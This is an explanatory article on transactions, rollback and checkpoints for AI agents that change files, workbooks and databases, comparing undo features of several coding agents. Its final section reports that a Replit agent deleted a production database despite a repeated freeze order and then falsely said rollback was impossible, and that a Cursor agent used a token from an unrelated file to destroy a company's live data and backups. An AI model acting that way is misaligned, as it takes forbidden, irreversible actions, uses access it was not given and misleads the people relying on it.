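# Transactions, rollback and invariant checks for AI agents that edit files, spreadsheets and databases

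## What is a transaction, and why does an AI agent's work need one?

A transaction is a group of changes to stored data that must take effect together or not at all. The standard example is a transfer between two bank accounts, where one balance goes down and the other goes up, and nobody should ever see only one of those changes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traced the idea to contract law, where two parties may negotiate for as long as they like but the signed deal binds both or neither. Database engineers implemented the idea during the 1970s and early 1980s, and banks and airlines came to depend on it.

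AI agents have given transactions a new use. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is the model's request for ordinary software to do something, such as write a file, query a database or send a message. Agents now change artifacts, which are lasting objects that people rely on, such as files, workbooks and databases. They usually do so without a transaction that covers the whole task.

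### How an agent's changes take effect

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, by which time the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls.

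The model only produces text. The runtime makes any changes to files, so a developer can intervene there. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for building on its Claude Code agent, describes hooks that intercept, alter or block a tool call before it runs, and permission rules that approve some tools automatically and refuse others. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

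An agent's tool call normally takes effect at once. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual runtime as treating each request as an independent operation and executing it directly against the underlying system. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that common frameworks treat an effect as settled the moment the tool returns. Databases also work this way unless the client requests otherwise. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, runs by default in "autocommit" mode, in which every statement is its own transaction and becomes permanent as soon as it succeeds, according to the manual page for its *BEGIN* command. An agent that sends three updates this way has run three separate transactions, even if the user intended them as a single change.

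### One invoice, three changes

Suppose a company's books show invoice 214 as 1,540 instead of 1,450 because someone swapped two digits. A user asks an agent to correct it, which means changing a cell in a workbook, updating a row in the payments database and emailing the supplier to confirm the amount. If the agent's process crashes partway through, the state of the books depends on which steps it had finished.

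| The run stops | Workbook | Payments database | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before any change | 1,540 | 1,540 | has heard nothing |
| after the workbook edit | 1,450 | 1,540 | has heard nothing |
| after the database update | 1,450 | 1,450 | has heard nothing |
| after the email, before the agent reports back | 1,450 | 1,450 | has the new figure, but the user has no confirmation |

Stopping just after the workbook edit does the most harm. The next payment run overpays the supplier by 90, but anyone who checks the workbook sees the correct amount.

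An agent can also stop partway through its work without a crash. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of tool-using rounds or the money spent on a run, and recommends a budget as a good default for agents in production. A run that hits its cap ends with an error result. If this happens after the agent updates the workbook but before it updates the database, the invoice is left half-corrected, just as it would be after a power cut.

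Rerunning a failed step can repeat one that already succeeded, because an error message does not always show whether the step happened. Mohammadi and colleagues, who test recovery by injecting faults into agent runs, distinguish a failure before the tool executes from a failure after the effect has occurred but before the reply arrives. An agent that gets no reply may be facing either one. They also inject timeouts and duplicate deliveries.

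| Step | After one run | After an accidental second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the workbook cell to 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Set the database row to 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Subtract 90 from the database row | 1,450 | 1,360 |
| Email the supplier | one message | two messages |

Setting a value is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Subtracting 90 and sending an email are not idempotent. The usual fix is to attach a unique key to the request so that the receiving system can discard duplicates. Toolmakers can also declare which calls are safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting tools to models, includes labels for read-only, destructive and idempotent tools, and a tool without labels counts as destructive and not idempotent. The labels are only hints, and the software that connects to a tool must treat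 them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### The ACID properties

Gray's paper listed atomicity, consistency and durability. Two years later, Haerder and Reuter's *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* added isolation and named the four properties ACID.

Atomicity means that all the changes happen or none do. Invoice 214 must end up either at 1,540 everywhere, or at 1,450 everywhere with the supplier informed. Haerder and Reuter also require that the user always know which outcome holds. An agent run that crashes right after sending the email fails this requirement, because all three changes went through but the user doesn't know that.

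Consistency means that a completed transaction leaves the data obeying its rules. These rules are called invariants, and they must hold before and after every transaction. One example is "debits equal credits". For the invoice, the invariant is that the workbook and the payments database show the same amount. The amounts will differ briefly between the two edits, so the invariant doesn't have to hold during the transaction.

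Isolation hides a transaction's unfinished changes from other users and programs. Suppose the agent has set the row to 1,450, a payment run reads that figure and pays it, and the user then cancels the correction because 1,540 was right. Restoring the row would not reverse the payment. Databases commonly prevent this with locks. A transaction locks each record when it reads or writes it, and any other transaction that needs conflicting access waits. In Gray's formulation, other transactions may read what a transaction has read, but must not read or write what it is changing.

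Durability means that once the transaction has completed, its results survive any later failure.

Most of this relies on a log. For every change, the database records the name of the transaction, the object, the old value and the new one. For the invoice row, those values are 1,540 and 1,450. To commit a transaction, which makes its changes final, the database writes a commit record to the log. To abort a transaction, which gives up its changes, the database works back through the log and restores the old values. After a crash, it uses the same log to undo the changes of every transaction that never committed and redo committed changes that had not yet reached the disk. The machine may fail again during this repair, so undo and redo must be idempotent. The database ensures this by using version numbers to check whether a change has already been applied.

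A rollback is a return to an earlier saved state, and the saved copy is a checkpoint. A rollback can also undo just part of a transaction. PostgreSQL lets a client set savepoints within a transaction, then discard the work done after one of them and keep the earlier work.

Every rollback also has a recovery boundary, the set of things it restores, and leaves everything outside it unchanged. Gray compared the log to the thread that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Following it back undid the walk in, but the Minotaur stayed dead. Aborting the agent's database transaction returns the row to 1,540 but doesn't restore the workbook or unsend the email. The same limit applies to agent frameworks that save checkpoints of their own progress. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's memory but doesn't undo an email it has sent.

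Gray therefore sorted actions by whether an abort must undo them and whether it can. Scratch files need no undoing. Ordinary database updates are "protected" actions, which the system must be able to undo. "Real" actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out, cannot be undone, so the system must delay them until commit. An email that the supplier has read is also an irreversible effect. Staging means keeping a change or message hidden from others until someone or something approves it. Chen and colleagues apply Gray's distinction to agents by giving "commit" two meanings. A local change commits when the runtime moves it into the real workspace, and an external effect commits when the runtime dispatches it.

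After a transaction commits, only another transaction can change its result. In Gray's example, an employer that has underpaid someone runs another transaction to pay the difference. This is compensation, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased. If the payment run has already sent 1,540, a refund of 90 compensates for the overpayment. A second email can correct a wrong first one, although the supplier will have read both.

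The terms "branch" and "diff" come from the tools programmers use to manage versions of their code. A branch is a separate version of an artifact that people or agents can change and later merge or throw away. A diff lists what differs between two versions. After a correct run, the diffs for the invoice contain one workbook cell and one database row. If the agent also "fixed" invoice 215, the diffs contain an extra line. That line records a collateral change, which is a change made during an ordinary task that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

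### Four assumptions that agents break

In 1981, Gray was not sure that the concept of a transaction would generalise beyond business data processing, and AI agents test whether it does. Database engineers could rely on four things that an agent's work does not provide.

The classical definition of a transaction assumes a trusted author. Haerder and Reuter base their definition of durability on the premise that "by definition, each transaction is correct", though they concede that faulty ones are inevitable and that only a countertransaction can remove their effects. Gray put failures from data-entry or authorisation errors at one transaction in 100 or more. In those systems, however, a programmer had written the transfer procedure in advance and a clerk supplied the account numbers and the amount, whereas an agent writes a new procedure for each task. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang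 and Li (2026) list what can go wrong with a plan that runs without errors, including a badly chosen tool, a stale observation and a result that differs from what the user meant. They propose redefining the ACID properties so that a commit depends on such matters. If the agent writes an incorrect invoice figure of 1,405 in both the workbook and the database, the change is still atomic and durable, and the two records agree.

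Databases are also designed for short transactions. Haerder and Reuter assumed 10 milliseconds to one second, and Gray "a second or two". Agent tasks run for minutes or hours (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, *Tracking State Footprints*, 2027). An agent that locks the payments row and then waits overnight for a manager's approval holds up every payment run that needs the row. Gray also reported that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for one another indefinitely, rise with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size produces sixteen times as many. He suggested that long transactions hold no locks while dormant, although other transactions could then see their unfinished updates.

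During a long task, the rules an agent works under can also change, a problem that locks on data do not address. Mozafari (2026), in *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION*, describes a compliance agent that saves its findings and pauses for approval. During the pause, operators publish a stricter policy and change what a risk score means. When the agent resumes, every call succeeds, but the report mixes the old rules with the new ones.

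A database can record which records a transaction touches as it runs, provided that every access passes through the database. It does not need the list in advance. IBM's IMS system tried requiring such advance declarations and dropped them in 1973, and locking records on access turned out to be simpler and more efficient. An agent's accesses, by contrast, are spread across local files, databases and web services, and some of what it depends on exists only in its context, the text available to the model. Mraz and colleagues accept that nobody can fix the set beforehand, and propose that the runtime record everything the agent observes through its inputs and tool calls. This extends the database's approach to several systems.

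An agent's work is also harder to replay after a failure. A database that reapplies logged values after a crash gets the same result every time, and a conventional program that reruns an aborted transaction on the same input and data generally does the same thing again. An agent may act differently. Mraz and colleagues observe that a rerun samples a different output from the model and may repeat external side effects. The agent's context is also hard to recover, because it is the product of earlier model outputs. A restarted agent might open the workbook, find 1,450, conclude that the correction is complete and leave the database at 1,540. Or it might email the supplier again in different words, so that a filter for identical messages lets the duplicate through. Mraz and colleagues propose that the runtime log every model output and tool response, then replay the recorded results up to the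 point of failure. Mozafari notes that a database can isolate transactions even if their internal computation is random, so an unpredictable model complicates recovery without ruling out isolation.

Mraz and colleagues expect better models to increase the need for transactions, because people will trust them with longer tasks and more consequential side effects. They seem right about three of the four assumptions. A more capable model is a more trustworthy author, but its process can still stop halfway through a long task, leaving changes spread over systems that share no log.

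### Undoing, preventing and noticing

Undoing a change, preventing a bad change and noticing that a change was bad are separate abilities, and a system can have any one of them without the others. Suppose an agent writes 1,405 instead of 1,450. A log or a backup can restore the earlier figure, but only after somebody has realised that 1,405 is wrong. A database rule that amounts must be positive blocks −1,450 but allows 1,405. A reviewer who compares the diff with the supplier's paper invoice will notice the error, but can't recall an email that has already been sent.

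Chen and colleagues sort existing safeguards by when they act: defences before the agent has planned anything, permission gates at the tool call, isolated environments for running commands, checks before release, and recovery afterwards. The early safeguards can stop damage but have little evidence to go on, while the later ones can examine what the agent did, though sometimes too late to prevent the damage. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that diagnoses an outage by reading logs that happen to contain a secret key, then summarises them and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, so a gate that examines one call at a time can easily miss the leak. A rollback after the message has been sent restores the files but leaves the secret in the channel.

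## What do today's agent tools restore when a change to files is undone?

Most coding agents can return the files in a project folder to an earlier state, but they differ in which changes they can undo. Claude Code restores what its own editing tools changed, but not most of the changes it made through shell commands. Codex's undo command was removed in April 2026. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, restore an agent's progress but not files. A snapshot of a virtual machine restores the whole machine, including running programs. None of these would recall the email about invoice 214, or reset the payments row if the database runs on another server.

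### How software protects files from bad changes

A program that overwrites a file in place can crash halfway and leave a mixture of old and new data. To avoid this, programmers write the new version to a temporary file in the same folder, force it onto the disk, then rename it over the original. On Unix-like systems the rename is atomic, so any program that opens the file gets either the whole old version or the whole new one. If the agent saves the invoice workbook this way, a crash leaves a readable file with either 1,540 or 1,450 in it. The technique protects only one file at a time and keeps no copy of the old version.

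Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, keeps old versions of a whole project. Each saved version, called a commit, includes every file that the user has asked Git to track. Git stores the new contents before it moves the branch's pointer to the new commit, so a crash before the pointer moves leaves the history unchanged. Restoring an old version is less safe, because Git rewrites the working files one after another and a crash partway through can leave only some of them restored. Git also leaves out files that the user never added or has told it to ignore, and these often include local databases, passwords and downloaded data.

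Many coding agents keep a shadow Git repository, which *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a separate repository that versions the agent's workspace without modifying the project's own history. They do this because committing to the project's own repository after every step would fill its history with half-finished work. The runtime determines what goes into the shadow repository, so it can include files that the project's repository ignores.

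With all of these methods, the agent changes the original files and the user relies on a saved copy. A copy-on-write branch stores changes separately from the originals. The branch starts out empty, and the agent reads the original files through it. When the agent first changes a file, the file system copies that file into the branch and makes the change there. Accepting the work copies the changed files back, and rejecting it deletes the branch. Until someone accepts the correction to invoice 214, a payment run that reads the workbook still gets 1,540.

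A full machine snapshot saves the disk and memory of a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. After a restore, programs that were running at the time of the snapshot continue from the same point. This method restores the most and usually uses the most computing resources.

### Three recovery boundaries

Companies often need to undo what agents do. In a 2026 enterprise survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue through agent failures. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agent state, and sorted them by recovery boundary:

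- Framework state is the agent's own record of its work, such as the conversation, its progress through a workflow and the steps still to come.
- Workspace state is the files in the project folder, sometimes together with the conversation.
- Operating-system or virtual-machine state is the disk, the memory and the running programs of the environment the agent works in.

The table uses their findings for LangGraph, CrewAI and E2B, a company that rents out isolated cloud machines for agents. The other entries come mainly from the makers' documentation. The Codex entry describes local sessions and also uses outside reports.

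| Tool and boundary | What it saves | When | For how long | What undo restores | What undo misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph (framework) | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps, if the developer turns saving on | No default limit | The workflow at a chosen point; later steps run again | Files and all outside effects |
| CrewAI (framework) | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | By default, after each completed task | Optional limit on the number | The workflow, without repeating completed tasks | Files and all outside effects |
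| Codex (framework) | The conversation | During the session | On the user's disk | The conversation | Changes to files |
| Claude Code (workspace) | Files that its editing tools change | At each prompt | Last 100 checkpoints, about 30 days | Those files, the conversation, or both | Most shell changes, most subagent edits, linked files |
| Cline (workspace) | All project files | After each tool use, including commands | No default limit | Files, conversation, or both | Files outside the project, running programs |
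| Hermes (workspace) | Project files up to 10 MB each | If turned on, before file edits and certain commands | 20 per project, 500 MB in all; deleted after 7 days without use | Files that Hermes wrote, and the last conversation turn; a full restore is optional | Nested repositories, files in containers, very large folders |
| Gemini CLI (workspace) | Project files, conversation, the pending tool call | If turned on, before a tool changes files | In local folders on the user's machine | All three | Files outside the project, running programs |
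| E2B (virtual machine) | Disk, memory, running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Until someone deletes it | A new machine in the saved state | Everything outside that machine |

A framework checkpoint lets a developer resume a long workflow after a crash without rerunning the finished steps. But if the developer restores a LangGraph checkpoint from before the invoice correction, the workbook still shows 1,450, and the resumed workflow repeats its later steps, including the email to the supplier.

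### The gap in Claude Code's checkpoints

A coding agent can change a file by calling an editing tool or by running a shell command. A call to an editing tool gives the runtime the file's name and the new text, so the runtime can copy the file before the edit. A shell command can start any program on the machine, so the runtime generally can't determine in advance which files the command will change.

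According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates checkpoints by backing up a file just before its Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool modifies it, and treats each user prompt as a restore point. A rewind deletes the files that those tools created and restores the earlier contents of the files they modified. Anthropic warns that checkpoints don't track files modified by shell commands, and recommends Git for permanent history.

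The gap was still there in November 2026, with one exception in Anthropic's instructions for developers. If an editing tool has already modified a file in the main conversation, a rewind also reverses what a later shell command did to that file, because a backup of it exists. What happens to invoice 214 therefore depends on how the agent made the correction:

| How the agent changes 1,540 to 1,450 | Figure after a rewind |
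| --- | --- |
| With the editing tool, in a plain-text table | 1,540 |
| With the editing tool, then again with a shell command in the same file | 1,540 |
| With a shell command only | 1,450 |
| With a script that opens an Excel workbook | 1,450 |
| Through a subagent running in the background | 1,450 |

The Excel case matters most for office work. An Excel workbook is a compressed archive that a text-editing tool can't usefully change, so an agent normally edits it by writing a short script and running it from the shell. Claude Code then has no backup of the workbook, though it may have one of the script. Rewinding also doesn't undo edits made by a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of the task, unless the subagent runs as a particular kind of skill in the foreground.

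The rewind menu offers to restore code only if the checkpoint has tracked changes. After a task done entirely by shell commands, the option is missing, which is a sign that a rewind won't undo the work. A mixed task is more misleading because the option still appears. If the agent edits a price list with its editing tool and then runs a script that updates the workbook from it, a rewind restores the old price list but leaves the workbook updated, a combination that never existed while the agent was working.

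Other tools avoid the gap by saving the project whether or not an editing tool changed it. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent takes a snapshot of the workspace when the user enters a prompt, before it does anything else. This requires a Git repository with at least one commit, so it probably won't work for a folder of invoices.

### Cline, Hermes and Gemini CLI

Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a shadow repository that receives a new commit after every tool use, including shell commands, and that captures files the project's own Git doesn't track. If the agent runs a script that rewrites the invoice workbook, the user can therefore undo the change, provided the workbook is in the project folder. Cline also saves checkpoints more often than Claude Code. If one prompt leads the agent to correct invoice 214 and then wrongly change invoice 215, the user can undo only the second edit, whereas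 Claude Code's rewind would undo both. Cline warns that checkpoints can slow the agent down and take up a lot of storage in very large projects.

Cline also argues that checkpoints make it practical to let the agent work without the user approving each action, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". This is fair for a bad edit to a project file, but not for a command that sends a message or changes a remote database, and those commands can be approved automatically too.

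Hermes, an open-source agent for general tasks, leaves checkpoints off by default because most users never roll back and the stored copies take up space, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. When checkpoints are on, Hermes takes a snapshot before its file tools run and before certain shell commands, such as those that delete, move or overwrite files. It takes at most one snapshot per folder in each turn of the conversation.

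A Hermes rollback is also designed to preserve the user's own work. Each time a file tool writes a file, Hermes records a fingerprint of the contents. On a rollback, it skips files that its tools never wrote and files that no longer match their fingerprints, which it treats as edited by the user since.

Suppose the agent saves a script with its file tool and then runs it to change the invoice workbook. Under these rules, the snapshot from just before the script was saved contains the old figure, 1,540, but an ordinary rollback skips the workbook because the file tool never wrote it, and reports it as one of the user's hand edits. To get 1,540 back, the user has to request a full restore, which also overwrites any real hand edits. If the agent runs the same code as a single Python command, without saving a script first, the command isn't on the list and there may be no snapshot at all.

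Google's Gemini CLI saves more context. *Checkpointing*, a page of its documentation, describes a feature, off by default, that stores a snapshot of the project in a shadow repository, the conversation, and the tool call that was about to run. After a restore, the agent proposes that call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. This suits a mistake that the user notices immediately. If the call wrote 1,405 and that figure was wrong, the user gets the old file back and can correct the figure before the call runs again.

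### Codex after its undo command

Codex also used to save files, but in the project's own repository. According to the commit message *feat: git tooling for undo*, it wrote a "ghost" commit there without attaching it to any branch or tag. This left the project's visible history unchanged, and Codex could later restore the working files from the hidden commit. OpenAI removed the feature on 27 April 2026. *Commit Graph* (2026), a mirror of Codex's change log, shows that the undo command now only reports that it is unavailable.

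Users could still rewind the conversation. According to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, a user can resume a session from an earlier checkpoint, but any incorrect code the agent has written since then stays on the disk. Users in */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, likewise report that branching a conversation doesn't undo code changes. The user who started the thread quotes Eric Traut's reply to the feature request on GitHub, which says that people use Git or "rely on Codex to undo its own work". The second method is compensation rather than rollback, because the agent has to recall or work out what was there before and can get it wrong.

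Codex relies more on limiting the damage in the first place. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, an agent on the user's own machine runs in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach, to reduce the risk of unwanted changes outside the workspace. The sandbox doesn't protect the files that the agent has permission to change. In the cloud, according to the manual, the agent works on a clone of the repository in an isolated environment. A bad run there affects only the clone, which the user can discard much like a copy-on-write branch.

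The Codex app can also give an agent its own worktree, a second working copy of a repository's files. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex App Worktree Lifecycle* that the app keeps about 15 worktrees by default and saves a snapshot before deleting one. The snapshot protects the agent's work from the app's own cleanup.

Outside developers have filled some of the gap. *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes DiffBack, which copies all the project's files, runs Codex, compares the result with the copies and lets the user accept or reject each file. In Vaughan's example, Codex modifies 30 files and the user keeps the changes to 28. Most built-in undo commands return to an earlier point in time, so they work poorly when the agent's good and bad changes are interleaved.

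### When files disappear

Suppose the agent runs a shell command that deletes the folder of last year's invoices. Claude Code can't restore the files unless an editing tool had already modified them. Cline has copies in its shadow repository if the folder was part of the project. Hermes takes a snapshot before a delete command if the user has turned checkpoints on and no file is over the size limit. A Codex user needs a Git commit or a backup to recover the files. On an E2B machine, recovery depends on whether the developer's code took a snapshot beforehand.

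None of the workspace tools can be relied on to restore a deleted folder that lies outside the project. Hermes and Gemini CLI both store their checkpoints in the user's home directory, so a command that wipes that whole directory deletes the checkpoints along with the original files, and only a copy on another machine survives.

Undo can also cause data loss. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that undo had deleted files in a project on a remote machine. A reply on behalf of Cursor confirmed that a bug made undo delete files instead of reverting them, and said a few other users had seen similar behaviour. On remote machines, it said, old state from the agent's session was affecting what undo acted on. The extent of this user's loss is known only from the user's own account. The failure is the reverse of Claude Code's shell gap, because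 undo changed files it should have left alone. Until it had a fix, Cursor advised making frequent Git commits before rolling back.

According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.216 a rewind in Claude Code wrote and deleted through links, which are file names that lead to a file stored elsewhere, so it could change files outside the project. It now skips linked files and reports how many it skipped. A rollback is itself a large automatic change to the user's files, so the user needs a way to undo it. Hermes provides this by taking a snapshot of the current state before each rollback.

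### Branches that leave the original alone

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces BranchFS, a copy-on-write file system for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch of the workspace. When the agent changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS records a marker so that the original doesn't reappear. Because the file system itself redirects changes to the branch, this works whether an editing tool, a script or an installer made them.

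When the first of several competing branches commits, BranchFS applies that branch's deletions to the parent, copies its modified files there and then invalidates the other branches, because they started from a state that is now out of date. BranchFS can't combine the results of two branches.

Wang and Zheng timed BranchFS on a laptop-class processor and took the median of ten trials. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files and 310 for one of 10,000, so the cost doesn't grow with the size of the project. The cost of committing or aborting depends on how much the agent changed:

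| Amount changed | Commit | Abort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 KB | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.51 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

BranchFS reached 19% of native read speed in its basic mode and 82% in a faster mode that bypasses BranchFS for unmodified files. The slowdown will barely affect an agent that waits between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds for each reply from its model.

Wang and Zheng describe the commit as atomic, but they measured only speed. They did not test what the parent folder contains if the machine loses power while BranchFS is copying files into it, which is the case database engineers would ask about first. BranchFS also avoids conflicts by making the parent read-only while branches exist, which creates the same problem for files as long-held locks do in a database. If the agent's correction to invoice 214 waits overnight in a branch for a manager's approval,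 nobody else can edit the original workbook.

BranchFS covers only files. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call that would also stop an abandoned branch's programs, but they have not implemented it. Aborting a branch does not undo network messages or other outside effects, and holding them back until commit is future work. Some links in a branch also point to the real files outside it.

### Restoring files and memory together

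If a rollback restores files but not the running programs that use them, those programs can overwrite the restored files. Suppose a spreadsheet program has the invoice workbook open with 1,450 in memory when a rollback returns the file on disk to 1,540. The next time the program saves, it writes 1,450 again. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) aim to restore files and programs together, fast enough for an agent to do it constantly.

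The DeltaBox paper reports that each step of a coding agent changed, on average, 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files. Copying the whole machine at every step would therefore mostly copy data that hasn't changed, so DeltaBox saves only the differences.

DeltaBox stores files in stacked layers. At a checkpoint, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. A rollback switches back to the old stack without copying any files. To preserve the agent's memory, DeltaBox makes a frozen duplicate of its process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. A rollback starts a new process from that duplicate. DeltaBox also writes a slower copy to disk as a fallback. The checkpoint itself is atomic. It becomes available only when DeltaBox has registered its file and memory parts as a pair, and after a rollback the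 agent receives no commands until both parts are restored.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other systems on recorded runs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs:

| System | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying files and rerunning earlier commands | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (virtual machine, run on their own server) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
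| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox does its checkpoint work while the agent waits for the model to reply, so the agent loses no time to it. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total running time with E2B, 46.3% with CubeSandbox and 1–2% with DeltaBox. These runs used a backtracking search method that averaged about 28 restores in 30 rounds. An agent that corrects invoices and rolls back once a week would gain far less.

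DeltaBox doesn't checkpoint files outside the task's repository, and the many branches it runs inside one virtual machine share those files. It also doesn't reverse changes on remote systems. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a database write requires support from the database, such as a transaction or a compensating action.

### When a full snapshot is worth taking

Restoring more state clearly helps when someone needs to undo damage. People also use snapshots to save progress, so that an agent that fails late can continue from a good intermediate point. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) tested in October whether continuing from a snapshot works better than starting again. Graviet works for Daytona, which supplied the snapshot technology.

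One experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model, on five command-line tasks of medium difficulty, with five trials per task and a million tokens per trial. One method used the tokens for up to three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, saved full snapshots along the way, and started up to two new agents from promising snapshots. The fresh-attempt method succeeded in 17 of the 25 trials, and the snapshot method succeeded in 6.

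Graviet and Shah found several reasons. The first attempt and later ones had to share one budget. A snapshot preserved both mistakes and progress, and the next agent tended to keep working around a wrong solution it had inherited. It also received the machine without the previous agent's understanding of it. In one case, an agent continuing from a snapshot used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000.

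The result reversed when the progress lay outside the project's files. Graviet and Shah built a task whose solution counted only if a database existed elsewhere on the machine. Starting from scratch and restoring the saved Git changes each solved none of five trials. Restoring the full snapshot solved four. In the fifth, the database was there, but the new agent declared the task complete without applying the last change. The Git method was almost certain to fail, since Graviet and Shah designed the task around state that Git doesn't store, but this setup is common in practice. If the invoice workbook is in a Git repository and the payments database is a file elsewhere on the same machine, Git can restore only the workbook, while a full snapshot can restore both.

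The main result is the more persuasive of the two, partly because it goes against Daytona's commercial interest. But it comes from testing one weak model on five tasks, and a stronger model may be better at noticing an inherited mistake.

### How many checkpoints are enough

In *RippleCP*, also published in October, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves after a crash. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 12 SWE-bench tasks and simulated a failure at a chosen step. The agent recovered from each failure twice, once from a checkpoint taken just before the failed step and once without that checkpoint. They compared the times across 106 recoveries.

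The first checkpoint in a task saved an average of 100 seconds (95% confidence interval 72 to 131), after subtracting the average of 4.4 seconds it took to make. A second checkpoint, one step later, made no measurable difference. It lost 1.1 seconds, with an interval for the saving of −9.5 to 8.4. The usual rule for conventional programs values a checkpoint by the work done since the last one, which would have made the second worth 42 seconds. That rule applies to programs that must repeat the lost work, whereas an agent works out a solution from scratch and can finish faster the second time.

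Akewar and Ranjan advise taking one checkpoint at the first safe point, and later ones only if the task has several slow steps. Faster checkpoints would barely change this result. If the second checkpoint had taken no time, as is nearly the case in DeltaBox, it would have saved about 3 seconds, which is well within the noise. But their tasks had only three or four steps, and the first step contained 74% of the work, so a second checkpoint could protect little more. The result could be quite different for a task that runs for hours.

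They also counted only the time needed to finish the task, but frequent checkpoints can also help undo damage. If the user edits the workbook by hand after the first checkpoint and the agent then overwrites those edits, a second checkpoint taken before the overwrite may hold the only copy of the user's work, even if it would save the agent no time.

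## How can an agent change a database without putting live data at risk?

File checkpoints don't cover a database on another server, so its safety depends on the database's own safeguards, those of the company that hosts it, and the agent's permissions. In two widely reported cases, an agent deleted a company's live database. In each case, the owner recovered the data through a safeguard he had not been counting on.

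### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted the app's production database, the one that holds live data. It contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

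Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. Neon, which supplied the databases, typically kept up to seven days of history for each one. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for its answer. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known then what he had since learned.

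So Replit had a working rollback but didn't separate test data from live data. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report on the loss, the same database served preview, testing and production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live data in a post of 20 July, carried by NDTV. Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, and gave the agent access to its documentation.

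### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database to a coding agent. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company's cloud host. This deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups.

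Accounts differ on which credential the agent used and which company hosted the database. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found and used an AWS key, which would point to Amazon's cloud. Crane describes a Railway token, as does Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and both print the same request to Railway's interface. Crane was publicly blaming Railway at the time, so their agreement settles that the credential and host were Railway's.

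Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token's scope. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, down to a single environment within a project, but concedes that the creation page didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have protected PocketOS, because the project-level tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where they work, not which operations they allow, and a token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to production.

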